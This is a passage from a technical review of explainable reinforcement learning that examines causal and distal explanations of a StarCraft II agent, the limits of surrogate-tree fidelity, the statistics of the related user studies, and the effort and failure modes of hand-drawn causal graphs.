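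The definition specifies the action that depends most on the present one, but the recurrent network learns which action usually *follows* it. The causal chain is supposed to correct for this by filtering the network's predictions. In StarCraft II it filters out little, because every chain in the graph ends with an attack, so "attack" passes whatever the agent is doing. The accuracy table scores only the decision tree, so it doesn't show whether the network picks the right action.

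*Distal Explanations* prints an old and a new answer to the same question, why the agent trained a marine and did not build barracks. Broken into parts, they compare as follows:

| | Action influence model | Distal explanation model |
|---|---|---|
| Present condition | none | the army is smaller than "the optimal number 18" |
| What the agent does | trains a marine | trains a marine |
| Immediate purpose | more soldiers | to enable an attack |
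| Goal | more destroyed units and buildings | more destroyed units and buildings |

The new answer is more informative because it includes a number and tells a newcomer that the soldiers are for attacking. A 90-person evaluation examined whether such answers also help people understand an agent better.

However, the explanation uses the wrong number to account for the agent's choice. In this example the agent has 10 soldiers, and according to the tree it would have built barracks if it had had 5. The figure of 18 appears nowhere in the working. The tree rules out barracks because the army is *above* a boundary, but the explanation gives the reason as a shortfall from an optimum. "The agent has ten soldiers; with five it would have built barracks" would have been more faithful to the surrogate tree.

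The phrase "to enable the action attack" also suggests a purpose that the agent may not have. A person who trains soldiers in order to attack has the attack in mind, but a model-free agent need not represent the attack at all. During training, making marines led to attacks and attacks led to reward, so adjustments to the network made the agent more likely to make marines in similar states. This explains how the agent acquired the habit, but the future attack may play no part in what the network computes now. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a truthful explanation must take into account the decision-maker's own computational process. By that standard, the distal action is useful information about what will probably happen next, but nobody has shown that enabling it is the agent's purpose.

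### What can a surrogate that predicts well still get wrong?

*Distal Explanations* treats how accurately the tree predicts the agent's actions as a measure of how faithful it is to the agent's policy. Surrogate trees and formulas are still common, and most researchers still score them this way, but work from 2025 and 2026 gives several reasons to be careful with this accuracy score.

Agreement can be high because the agent mostly repeats the same action. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trained a tree with 100 leaves to imitate an agent that reconfigures an electricity grid, and the tree agreed with the agent in 78.3 per cent of test states. But one leaf covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and always gives action 147. If the test states are spread across the leaves in the same proportions, the other 99 leaves account for at most 10.4 percentage points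 of the agreement, and always answering "147" would have scored at least 67.9 per cent. *ReShap* (2026) fits simple surrogates to agents playing Atari games. For one learning algorithm, the recorded play in each of two games contained only one action, so one of the surrogates had nothing to learn. Always guessing that action would have matched the agent perfectly without explaining its choices.

An average error rate can also hide frequent errors about the action somebody asks about. The StarCraft II tree is wrong in 2.6 per cent of states. If the agent builds depots in only 2 per cent of states, the tree could be wrong about every depot and still have that error rate. *ReasonX* (2026) attaches a separate fidelity to each leaf, which is the estimated probability that the original model gives the same output there. A program that explained why the agent built a depot could then report how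 reliable the tree is about depots.

Agreement does guarantee something about how well the surrogate plays. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* proves a bound for any deterministic imitator, and applies it to lists of if-then rules that imitate an agent. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) writes ε for the share of states in which the imitator disagrees with the agent's most probable action, weighted by how often the agent visits them and how soon. If no reward exceeds R in size, the imitator loses at most

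2Rε / (1 − γ)²

of the agent's expected return. Take ε = 0.026, the StarCraft II tree's error rate, with R = 1. When γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 5.2, where the best conceivable return is 10. When γ is 0.99, the loss is at most 520, where the best conceivable return is 100, so the guarantee is empty. A few mistakes can be ruinous in a long game if they come at the wrong moments.

How often a surrogate agrees with an agent is not a reliable guide to how well the surrogate plays. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a surrogate that agreed with its Ms. Pac-Man agent 82.9 per cent of the time and played badly, and another that agreed with its Road Runner agent only 54.7 per cent of the time and played better than the agent did. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found something similar outside games when he trained a linear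 formula to imitate a neural network that estimates medical insurance costs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the formula matched the network at 0.92 but matched the real costs at only 0.67. The network matched the real costs at 0.87 and a linear formula fitted directly to them reached 0.78, so the imitation had lost the network's advantage in accuracy.

These results are as relevant to "why was the action a good idea?" as to "why did the agent choose it?". A tree can closely match an agent's routine moves but miss the few that win matches. Such a tree is a poor guide to good play, even though it describes the agent fairly accurately.

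Ordinary surrogates also discard how strongly the agent preferred one action to another. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) points out that standard methods match the agent's behaviour but disregard the values it assigned to its actions. If the agent estimated a return of 7.2 for the depot and 6.9 for the barracks, the answer to the contrastive question "why not barracks?" should be that the two were nearly tied. A tree trained only on the agent's actions would give the same answer whether the barracks estimate was 6.9 or 1.0. The paper's method divides the possible states into regions, each with a simple policy, and uses the agent's value estimates to find regions where the imitation is not good enough and another policy is needed.

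The most serious objection would stand even if a surrogate always agreed with the agent. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks, differing only in their random starting values, to copy the same expert in a taxi game where a driver with limited fuel has to complete five jobs. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, and found that 82 of the networks visited the same states, took the same actions and always completed the five jobs.

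The 82 networks differed internally. Gross and colleagues ranked the inputs by how much a small change in each would affect a network's output. Some networks were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's horizontal position, and others were the reverse. The rankings they print mostly differ by only a few places, and such sensitivity scores only roughly indicate what a network relies on. Their next test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on any explanation method. They gave five of the networks more jobs to complete. With seven jobs, one network always succeeded, one succeeded 94 per cent of the time, one succeeded 18 per cent of the time, and two never did.

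A surrogate tree trained on the five-job game would fit all five networks equally well, so it would produce the same explanation for each. But the networks used different rules that gave the same actions in every state the shorter game could reach. Gross and colleagues call such explanations "underdetermined". The StarCraft II tree's explanations have even weaker support, because the tree doesn't match its agent's action in every state and nobody has checked the states outside the recorded matches.

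Language models provide a partial parallel. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) asks when researchers can study an open model in place of a closed one. The team gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted single words to see how each model's leaning toward yes or no changed. The typical pair of models agreed at 0.719 on the answers but at only 0.168 on the effects of the deletions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the difference arises because models that know the right answer will agree on it whatever their reasons. Deleting whole sentences instead gave figures of 0.718 and 0.451, and most of that gap vanished among questions with the same correct answer. These models had not learned to imitate each other, so the figures don't carry over to surrogate trees, but the same confounding factor applies. Two competent StarCraft II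 players will often make the same move because it is the right move, so their agreement is evidence of competence more than of shared reasons.

An experiment on the agent would be better evidence. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they act. It distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which a researcher can assess from recorded behaviour, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires intervening in the process. A simple test between these two is to change the state and run the real policy, without looking inside the network. For the barracks answer, a researcher would give the agent's network a state with three barracks and a small army, then change the three to two and see whether its choice switches from a depot to barracks.

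In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on this principle. They trained three agents to play Crafter, an open-world game of gathering and crafting. One had extra incentives to find diamonds, one to hoard items, and one to leave monsters alone, so that general knowledge of the game would not be enough to explain any of them. An evaluator reads an explanation and derives five predictions about what the agent would do if the state changed in a particular way. A program then makes each change and runs the agent. Predictions based on the best system's explanations were correct 46 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the best competing system. Kim and colleagues caution that the score depends on which predictions the evaluator draws, so it is not the share of true statements in an explanation. The test is still harder than predicting recorded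 play, because an explanation that only describes how to play Crafter well will fail whenever the agent plays differently.

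## Do people understand the agent better with these explanations?

People who saw causal explanations of the StarCraft II agent predicted its next action better than people who saw none. The inventors of the models tested this in two experiments, one with 120 people and one with 90. With the action influence model, people got a little over one more prediction right out of every eight, but only in one of the three scenarios. The distal explanation model did better, though its strongest result comes from a task that did not test how well people predicted the agent.

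### The 120-person experiment

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. They divided them equally into four groups, which differed in what participants saw when they asked about an action:

- *No explanation*: only the video of the game.
- *Relevant variables*: a sentence of the form "Action A is likely to increase relevant variable P", based on a 2009 template, with a diagram of states and actions.
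- *Causal*: the action influence model's answer, with the relevant part of the causal graph.
- *Detailed causal*: the same kind of answer from a larger graph that included "atomic actions", presumably the basic commands that make up the agent's four actions.

Each session lasted about 40 minutes. Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions, and anyone who failed a check on this did not continue. The rest watched five 15-second clips. After each clip, they could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action, as often as they liked, and they rated the explanations.

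Participants then watched eight new 10-second clips and predicted what the agent would do next in each. In four clips, the agent's behaviour followed a causal chain from the earlier clips but with different numbers. In the other four, participants had to combine several chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16.

| Group | Mean score | Lead over no explanation | Lead over relevant variables |
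|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 2.40 (p = 0.006) | 1.97 (p = 0.034) |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 1.67 (p = 0.097) | 1.23 (p = 0.316) |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.43 (p = 0.930) | |
| No explanation | 8.53 | | |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The p-values above come from the paper's table of pairwise comparisons; the paper's text swaps 0.006 and 0.034. The leads also imply a mean of 10.93 for the causal explanations rather than 10.90, probably because of rounding.

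The causal group did significantly better than both baselines. Its lead over the relevant-variable group is uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.10 to 3.83 points. More detail in the graph didn't help. With all groups combined, scores were slightly lower on the clips that showed novel behaviour.

The test gave one point for each "I don't know", so someone who gave that answer eight times would score 8, only half a point less than the average for people with no explanation. But hardly anyone chose that option. When Madumal and colleagues rescored the test to give it no credit, the means fell by about a tenth of a point at most, which implies fewer than ten such answers among 960. The score is therefore roughly twice the number of correct predictions, so the causal group got about 68 per cent right and the group without explanations about 53 per cent.

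People who had only watched the agent play predicted its actions correctly 53 per cent of the time, which may be barely better than guessing. Participants chose from three descriptions, one of which was apparently "I don't know". If so, only two were actions, and guessing between them would be right half the time.

Within the causal group, the number of questions a participant asked had no significant correlation with their score (p = 0.33). This is some evidence against the idea that the answers taught people about the agent, since people who read more explanations should probably have learned more. However, a group of 30 is too small to rule out a correlation, and confused participants may have asked the most questions.

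### Does naming a later action help?

The second experiment, in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared no explanation, the action influence model and the distal model. It used three scenarios built with StarCraft II:

- *Adversarial*: the agent builds a base and destroys the enemy's, as before.
- *Rescue*: the agent finds a missing unit and brings it home by air, with an armed escort.
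- *Collaborative*: the agent and the participant each control one side of a divided map. Together they put up a series of structures that leads to an "elite" unit, which the participant has to take to a base.

Each of the 90 participants went through all three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation. The pairings varied between participants, so 30 people saw each one. Participants made four predictions per scenario, choosing from three actions and "I don't know", and earned a bonus for high scores.

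The table below gives the percentage of correct answers. The first p-value in each cell comes from a test that compares proportions and the second from a t-test, which compares average scores.

| Scenario | None | Causal | Distal | Causal v. none | Distal v. none | Distal v. causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38 | 53 | 60 | 0.019 / 0.056 | <0.001 / <0.001 | 0.297 / 0.325 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 | 0.130 / 0.169 | 0.001 / 0.010 | 0.095 / 0.221 |
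| Collaborative | 46 | 50 | 81 | 0.518 / 0.537 | <0.001 / <0.001 | <0.001 / <0.001 |

In every scenario, people did better with the distal model's explanations than with no explanation. The distal model's explanations worked better than the older model's only in the collaborative scenario. The older model's explanations worked better than no explanation only in the adversarial scenario, and only on one of the two tests.

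*Distal Explanations* reports two values for the older model in the adversarial scenario, 0.53 and 0.50. The 0.50 is almost certainly an error, because comparing 0.60 with 0.53 gives the published test statistic of 1.085, while comparing it with 0.50 would give about 2.42. Neither result would be significant.

A more serious problem is that the test treats four answers from one person as if they came from four people. The same arithmetic shows this, because the published statistics come out right only if each condition contains 120 answers, from 30 people making four predictions each. Someone who has misunderstood the game will tend to get several answers wrong, so 120 answers from 30 people contain less information than 120 answers from 120 people, and the p-values are probably too small.

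The t-test is safer if it uses one total per person, as it seems to. But its p-values match a paired test, which is meant for comparing the same people under both conditions. Nobody saw the same scenario twice, so each pair would have contained two different people. There is also no correction for making nine comparisons. Dividing 0.05 by nine gives a stricter threshold of about 0.0056. The distal model's lead over no explanation meets this threshold on both tests in the adversarial and collaborative scenarios, as does its lead over the older model in the collaborative scenario. Its lead in the rescue scenario meets the threshold only on the test of proportions, and the older model's lead in the adversarial scenario meets it on neither test.

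Still, the two experiments agree well on the adversarial game, which both tested. The action influence model raised the share of correct predictions by 15 percentage points each time, from 53 to 68 per cent in the first experiment and from 38 to 53 per cent in the second. Scores may have been lower in the second experiment because it offered an extra action, and a guess among three actions is right only a third of the time. The statistical evidence from the second experiment is weak on its own, but it makes the effect more believable because it repeats the first result.

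The increase from 50 to 81 per cent in the collaborative scenario is the largest difference between the two models, but it needs a different interpretation because participants were asked "What would you do next?" rather than "What will the agent do next?" The team's task was a sequence of building steps, each making the next one possible. A distal answer names a later action, so it gives the participant part of that sequence. This is useful to a teammate and a good reason to include later actions in explanations. But a written list of the steps might have helped as much without mentioning the agent.

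### What did the participants learn from?

In the first experiment, the causal group saw both a sentence and a piece of the graph. No group saw only one of them, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the words. Most of it may well have come from the graph, which showed links, such as those involving army size, that the sentence left out. The relevant-variable group also had a diagram, so merely having one doesn't explain the causal group's lead, but the two diagrams contained different information.

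Participants may also have learned about StarCraft II rather than about this agent. Most were not experienced players, and on a five-point scale they rated their experience at 2.02 on average in the first experiment and 1.47 in the second. An explanation that connects barracks to soldiers and soldiers to victory would help such people predict any sensible player. A useful comparison group would have received a short lesson on the game with no mention of the agent. If that group had predicted the agent's actions just as well, the explanations would have helped by teaching participants the game.

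There is some evidence against this. Self-rated experience of StarCraft II did not correlate significantly with the score in either experiment (p = 0.45 and p = 0.133), although it should have if knowledge of the game were all that mattered. Both papers suggest that their scenarios differed too much from the ordinary game for experience to help. But the average ratings were so low that there may have been too few experienced players to show a correlation.

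The baselines were also easy to beat. In one, people got no explanation, and in the other, they got a templated sentence stating that an action will probably increase some variable. Neither experiment compared the causal answers with, for example, a list of the conditions in a decision tree, which would have tested whether the causal graph adds anything.

Both experiments used clips of 10 to 15 seconds, though the full match in the first lasted 22 minutes. In at least the first experiment, the program generated the answers beforehand. Researchers who choose clips in advance can avoid, even unintentionally, moments for which the program has no good answer. Someone using the system live could ask about any moment, including why the agent attacked, a question to which the action influence model gives a circular answer. The inventors also designed the tests and chose the baselines, so a test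 by another team on randomly chosen clips would be more convincing.

### Is predicting the next action the right test?

Researchers outside games also worry that people can predict a system without understanding it. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) measures how well people predict a model's output, but accuracy may reflect "both domain intuition and learned model logic". It therefore also asks participants how the model works and has them find the regions where it goes wrong, which general knowledge of the subject will not reveal. The StarCraft II equivalent of finding those regions would be to predict the agent's blunders.

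Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, cite the 120-person experiment as an example of next-action prediction. They say this measure is easy to check and usable in almost any environment. They object that the next action can be easy to guess, and that a single action reveals little when an agent takes hundreds or thousands to reach a goal. They also object that the measure rules out any explanation that mentions the next action, even when mentioning it would be useful. They recommend including a group that receives no explanation, which both StarCraft II experiments did.

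The main alternative is to ask people what the agent is trying to achieve. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each for a different reward. One ate dots, one hunted ghosts after eating energy pills, one tried to survive and one tried to lose a life as quickly as possible. The 100 participants saw moments from the game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had, so guessing at random would be right 25 per cent of the time.

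| Explanation | Correct goal (%) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7 | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the image that influenced the action | 22.5 | 3.23 |

The third row is the most relevant here because it shows that knowing the agent's next move is not enough to know its goal. Anyone who reads that row's sentence knows exactly what the agent will do next and would get full marks on next-action prediction. Yet participants who read it identified the goal scarcely more often than by guessing.

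The average in the second row is misleading because the reward forecast did well for only one goal, losing a life, which participants identified 50.5 per cent of the time. This was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, their accuracy with the forecast was close to chance.

The ranking of the four methods should carry less weight than these two observations, because Towers helped develop three of the methods, including the top-ranked one, and each participant answered only four questions per method. Some participants also said that the explanations or the task confused them. None of the methods used a causal graph.

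This test also wouldn't work for action influence answers as they stand. Their template ends by stating the goal, so a participant could copy the goal without learning anything about the network. The goal would have to be removed first, which would reduce the answer for "build supply depot" to a desire for more supply depots.

Gyevnar and Towers also propose asking which change to the state would make the agent choose a different action. This would suit the distal model, whose "why not?" answers are based on such changes. But a good explanation would already contain the solution, so the question would have to be about a different state from the one explained. The test would also require running the real agent in the changed state, which neither StarCraft II experiment did.

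### Satisfaction and trust

People's ratings of their own understanding are easier to collect than predictions but are a poor substitute for them. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the training video, although their accuracy was nearly twice as high with the video. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 20.8 per cent of the time. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and how well people thought they had understood an explanation.

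The ratings in the 120-person experiment are consistent with this. On five-point scales, the causal group rated its explanations significantly higher than the relevant-variable group did for completeness (by 0.87), sufficient detail (1.01) and satisfaction (0.74). The difference for "understand" was 0.40 and not significant (p = 0.316). Compared with the no-explanation group, the causal group gave significantly higher ratings only for sufficient detail. The relevant-variable group gave slightly lower ratings than the no-explanation group on all four scales.

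In the 90-person experiment, the researchers counted how often people gave the top rating of 5. In the collaborative scenario, the distal model received significantly more 5s than the older model on all four scales. For "understanding", 42 per cent of its ratings were 5s, compared with 19 per cent for the older model. It led significantly only on sufficient detail in the adversarial scenario, and not on any scale in the rescue scenario. Counting only top ratings ignores changes lower on the scale, such as a move from 2 to 4. The tests also treat 120 ratings from 30 people as independent.

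The first experiment measured trust by asking participants whether they found the agent predictable, reliable and safe and felt confident in it. No comparison was significant, although the abstract lists trust among the measures on which causal explanations performed better. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that perhaps the agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". Trust is a flawed measure if the agent plays badly, because an explanation that helps people understand it should then make them trust it less.

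In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) measured trust with a different kind of agent, a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which chooses actions from goals, plans and conditions written by its designers. The explanation can therefore cite the agent's real reasons, without the doubt about fidelity that a surrogate tree raises. Winikoff showed people six scenarios with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, one received shorter contrastive explanations and one received none.

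Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less sure that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex.

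The study's design limits the evidence it provides about understanding in two ways. It asked people whether they understood the system but never had them predict what it would do. Winikoff also excluded 27 of the 131 participants who passed the attention checks because their answers to a short and a long set of trust questions disagreed. Careless answering is a reasonable explanation for such disagreements, but removing a fifth of the sample based on the quantity under study could affect the result.

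### Do "why not?" answers help?

Neither StarCraft II experiment can show the separate effects of answers to "why?" and "why not?" questions, because participants could ask both and the published scores do not separate them. Winikoff's study compared contrastive answers with full ones. People preferred the contrastive answer in two scenarios, the full answer in two others, and neither in the remaining two.

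In one of the failures, a robot has cooked one side of a pancake and flips it with a spatula. The full explanation mentions that the first side is ready and that the robot has a spatula. The contrastive explanation is "I did this because I have a spatula." This explains why the robot used a spatula rather than tossing the pancake, which was the foil chosen for the study. It doesn't help a person who wonders why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. Winikoff thinks this kind of mismatch probably explains why people preferred the full explanation, and recommends letting users name the foil. The StarCraft II interface did this, at least for actions, by having participants select the action they wanted to ask about.

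In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) tested "why not?" answers separately, for teams of agents that each follow their own policy and see only their own surroundings. Their program records the order in which the agents complete tasks over many runs and identifies which conditions are missing when a task fails. It marks a condition with "may" if the order of events is uncertain. For example, if someone asks why agents 2 and 4 don't complete task C when only task A is done, it might answer that task B may need to be completed first.

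To test such an answer, the researchers showed participants a map on which a task had failed, along with the explanation, then showed them a second map and asked for a prediction. This keeps the explanation from giving away the solution, because participants have to apply the reason to a new case. The 21 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, did significantly better with the new explanations than with a baseline on "why not?" questions and on questions about when agents do a task and what they do afterwards.

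The differences were between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations, where 0.8 usually counts as large. The main reason is probably the baseline, which Boggess and colleagues made by applying a single-agent method to each agent separately and merging the results. It could therefore leave out dependencies between agents that participants needed to answer the questions. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much either kind of explanation helped compared with just looking at the map.

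A companion study by the same team tested summaries of the agents' behaviour, instead of answers to questions, with 20 people. On average, participants answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.10 with the old ones. They learned their scores before they rated the summaries, yet they rated the new ones significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness.

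## How much work does the causal graph take, and where does it fail?

A person has to choose the variables, draw the arrows between them and write the sentences before the action influence model can answer any questions. The StarCraft II graph is small enough for one person to draw and check, but the number of decisions rises steeply in larger games. A single mistake can also make an answer false even though it still sounds right.

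### What a person supplies

The distal explanation model needs the same graph as its predecessor, so this list applies to both.

| What the person supplies | In the StarCraft II match |
|---|---|
| State variables with readable names | nine, such as "supply depots" and "army size" |
| A short list of actions | four, where the full game has far more |
| Arrows and their directions | from barracks to army size, for example, and not the reverse |
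| The action on each arrow | "train offensive unit" on the arrow from barracks to army size |
| The variables that count as goals | destroyed units and destroyed buildings |
| Sentence templates | one that gives the immediate purpose and then the goal |

Most of these are judgements about the game, but the goals also depend on the agent. Two agents can play the same game for different rewards, as the diamond-hunting and hoarding agents in Crafter did. The program will give both agents the same goal unless somebody changes the goal variables.

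The published StarCraft II explanation template uses "more" for every variable, which suits depots, soldiers and destroyed buildings. An agent that lands a spacecraft usually needs to slow down, so for that game someone would also have to mark which variables the agent should reduce.

The program learns the equations quickly. Once the records of play were stored, Madumal and colleagues fitted the StarCraft II equations in 0.14 seconds using linear regression and 3.33 seconds using a small neural network. The distal model also learns its decision tree and recurrent network from records. Neither model adds, removes or reverses an arrow, so a mistake in the graph remains however long the agent trains.

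### From 288 possible arrows to 8,700

An arrow can run from any variable to any other, so n variables allow n(n − 1) arrows. If each arrow can be labelled with any of k actions, there are kn(n − 1) possible labelled arrows.

| | 9 variables, 4 actions | 30 variables, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible arrows | 9 × 8 = 72 | 30 × 29 = 870 |
| Possible labelled arrows | 4 × 72 = 288 | 10 × 870 = 8,700 |

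The StarCraft II graph has 12 of the 288 possible labelled arrows. Leaving out each of the other 276 is also a decision, because it means the first variable has no direct effect on the second when the agent takes the action that labels the arrow.

It is quicker to ask which variables each action changes, and then what the size of each change depends on, than to go through the arrows one at a time. For StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables, the designer would start with 36 questions. Five of the answers are yes, and each of these leaves eight other variables to consider as causes, which adds 40 questions for a total of 76. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) also count the model's equations by pairing actions with variables, with one equation for every pair.

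With 30 variables and 10 actions, there are 300 questions about what the actions change. If each action changes two variables, there are another 20 × 29 = 580 questions about causes. The total of 880 is about a tenth of 8,700, but still more than eleven times the total for StarCraft II.

Some of these questions are also much harder than others. Building barracks clearly changes the number of barracks. It is less obvious whether the army's health directly affects how many buildings it destroys, or matters only because healthy units survive longer. Two good players might draw this part of the graph differently.

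Large graphs are harder to draw and to use. Krajna and colleagues note that complete causal chains can become too long in large graphs. *CausalXRL* learns its arrows from data but still lists graphs with hundreds of variables as an unsolved problem, partly because they are hard to display.

### How many hours does it take?

Neither paper on the StarCraft II models reports how long the graphs took to draw, how many people worked on them or whether a second expert would have drawn the same arrows. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* says only that the team made the graphs by hand for its StarCraft II scenarios and five standard tasks, and that this may be infeasible in larger domains. There is no known measurement of drawing time or agreement between experts for any game.

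The nearest figures come from medicine, where researchers draw similar graphs to decide which variables a study should account for. *Building causal models in pain research* describes a workshop to develop a graph with eight researchers, some of whom knew the subject and others statistics. Beforehand, the organisers gave them a half-day introduction to causal graphs, a one-hour refresher and several articles to read. If half a day is four hours and everyone attended, the preparation took about 40 person-hours, not counting the reading.

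Careful procedures take longer still. *Reflection on modern methods* describes a four-phase process that begins with a brainstormed draft and ends by combining the graphs of the experts and the research team. In *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, reviewers turn the conclusion of each published study into a small graph, assess every arrow in it, and keep a log of their decisions.

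Most causal graphs published in medical journals show little sign of such care. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 of them. The researchers reported involving experts for only 11 of the graphs, and for 50 they gave no basis for the arrows.

A causal graph of a game should take less time to build and cause less disagreement than one of chronic pain, whose causes nobody fully understands. People wrote the rules of StarCraft II, and anyone can look up what a supply depot does. This helps with arrows that restate a rule, but less with arrows about what wins battles, such as the one from army health to destroyed buildings.

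### What happens if one arrow is missing?

A designer could easily forget the arrow from supply depots to army size, because barracks produce the soldiers and a depot only raises the limit on how many there can be.

The answers to "why train a soldier?", "why attack?" and "why build barracks?" stay the same, because their chains don't pass through depots. The answer to "why build a supply depot?" changes because depots now have no outgoing arrow, which makes them a goal in this model. If the program follows the definitions literally, it will answer that the agent built a supply depot to have more supply depots, because its goal is to have more supply depots.

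This is false because the agent earns no reward for depots. But the sentence is grammatical, and a newcomer who has watched the agent build several depots could easily believe it.

A programmer could avoid this by listing the goals separately. The search from depots would then find no goal, and the answer would either stop at "to have more supply depots" or disappear. If the programmer had also written the goal into the template as fixed text, the answer would be identical to the original. It would be true, but the graph would no longer support it, and a reader would have no way to tell.

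The distal model loses even more. Its answer about the depot cited the small army, the only condition in the tree that was also on the depot's causal chain. Without the arrow, the filter removes that condition too. It also rejects any later action, because training and attacking are no longer on the chain.

#### A wrong number with a perfect fit

The missing arrow also distorts answers about barracks. Take the invented army equation used earlier:

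army size = 2 + 8 × depots + 6 × barracks.

Suppose that this equation is exactly right and that, in every record, the agent had one fewer depot than barracks. Without the depot arrow, the program can use only barracks to predict army size, and the best formula becomes

army size = −6 + 14 × barracks.

With one depot and two barracks, both equations give an army of 22. They give the same result on every record, so the regression fits perfectly without the arrow. But if the agent had built a third barracks and no depot, the correct equation would give an army of 28, and the faulty one would give 36.

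Action-prediction accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake either. The depot equation uses the number of workers, so the mistake doesn't change it, and the faulty army equation gives the same outputs as before in the recorded states. The test is even less informative for the distal model, because its decision tree learns without the graph and would score the same even if every arrow were wrong.

#### Can data test the graph?

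Madumal and colleagues defend the hand-drawn graph as much easier to specify than the full dynamics of the game, and as testable with data.

The causal graph takes less work to specify than a full model of the dynamics. A linear model of the full dynamics would predict each of the nine variables after each of the four actions, using all nine current values. That is 36 equations with ten numbers in each, or 360 numbers. The five equations for the StarCraft II graph contain only 17 numbers, and the program finds all of them. The person only has to decide which 12 influences exist.

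The second part needs a better test than goodness of fit. Such a test is easy to run in games, because a designer can run as many matches as necessary. For example, the designer could limit the agent to one depot in 100 matches and allow three in another 100, keeping the number of barracks the same throughout. If the armies were smaller in the first set, the missing arrow would be obvious. *Distal Explanations* says its graphs can easily be verified with data, but neither paper reports such an experiment.

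A missing variable is harder to notice than a missing arrow. Many quantities in a StarCraft II match grow with time, but the game's causal graph has no variable for time. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* makes the search for such common causes a separate step. *CausalXRL* includes elapsed game time when learning a graph, so that two things that happen at the same stage of a match aren't mistaken for cause and effect. It then hides the time variable in the graphs that explain particular moments, because people might misinterpret it. Someone who draws a graph mainly to produce good explanations may leave time out, since "because four minutes had passed" is rarely a satisfying answer.

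### What a graph with actions on its arrows can't represent

Some problems would remain even if the designer made no mistakes.

#### Feedback

The arrows in a causal graph can't form a loop, but games are full of loops. In StarCraft II, workers gather minerals, and players spend minerals on more workers. The nine-variable graph avoids this loop by leaving minerals out. The usual solution is to copy each variable at every time step, so that workers now affect minerals later, and those minerals affect workers later still. Yu and colleagues' graphs work this way. But a person drawing such a graph by hand would need 180 nodes for nine variables over 20 steps, even if the same arrows repeat at each step.

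The rule for goals causes a related problem that doesn't require a loop. Destroying an enemy barracks means fewer enemy soldiers appear later, so an arrow from destroyed buildings to destroyed units would be realistic. But destroyed buildings would then have an outgoing arrow and no longer count as a goal, so adding this accurate arrow would make the program's account of the agent's goals wrong.

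Allowing loops can make a causal graph harder to understand. The graphs in *CausalXRL* contain them, and one shows two types of soldier each reducing the number of the other. An experienced strategy player in its study found this loop hard to understand until the experimenter explained it. The loop represented a trade-off, since producing more of one type meant producing less of the other.

#### Continuous actions

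Each arrow needs a named action, so the list of actions must be finite. The agent in BipedalWalker instead sets the force of each of four motors to any value within a range. A designer could divide each range into low, medium and high, but that gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. With the task's 14 state variables, there would be 14,742 possible labelled arrows, and the differences between many of the 81 actions would mean nothing to a person.

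#### Straight-line equations

Madumal and colleagues list the linearity assumption as a limitation of their experiment. It is the least serious of these problems because it affects only the equations, which a designer can replace with a small neural network without redrawing the graph.

#### Pixels and other raw inputs

Many game-playing agents receive an image or a grid of numbers instead of a list of named quantities. MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research, describes each square of a 16 × 16 map with 27 features, for a total of 6,912 numbers. A causal graph with a node for each number would have almost 48 million possible arrows, even without actions. *CausalXRL* therefore uses counts of each type of unit. Experts chose these counts, and a program calculates them from the grid.

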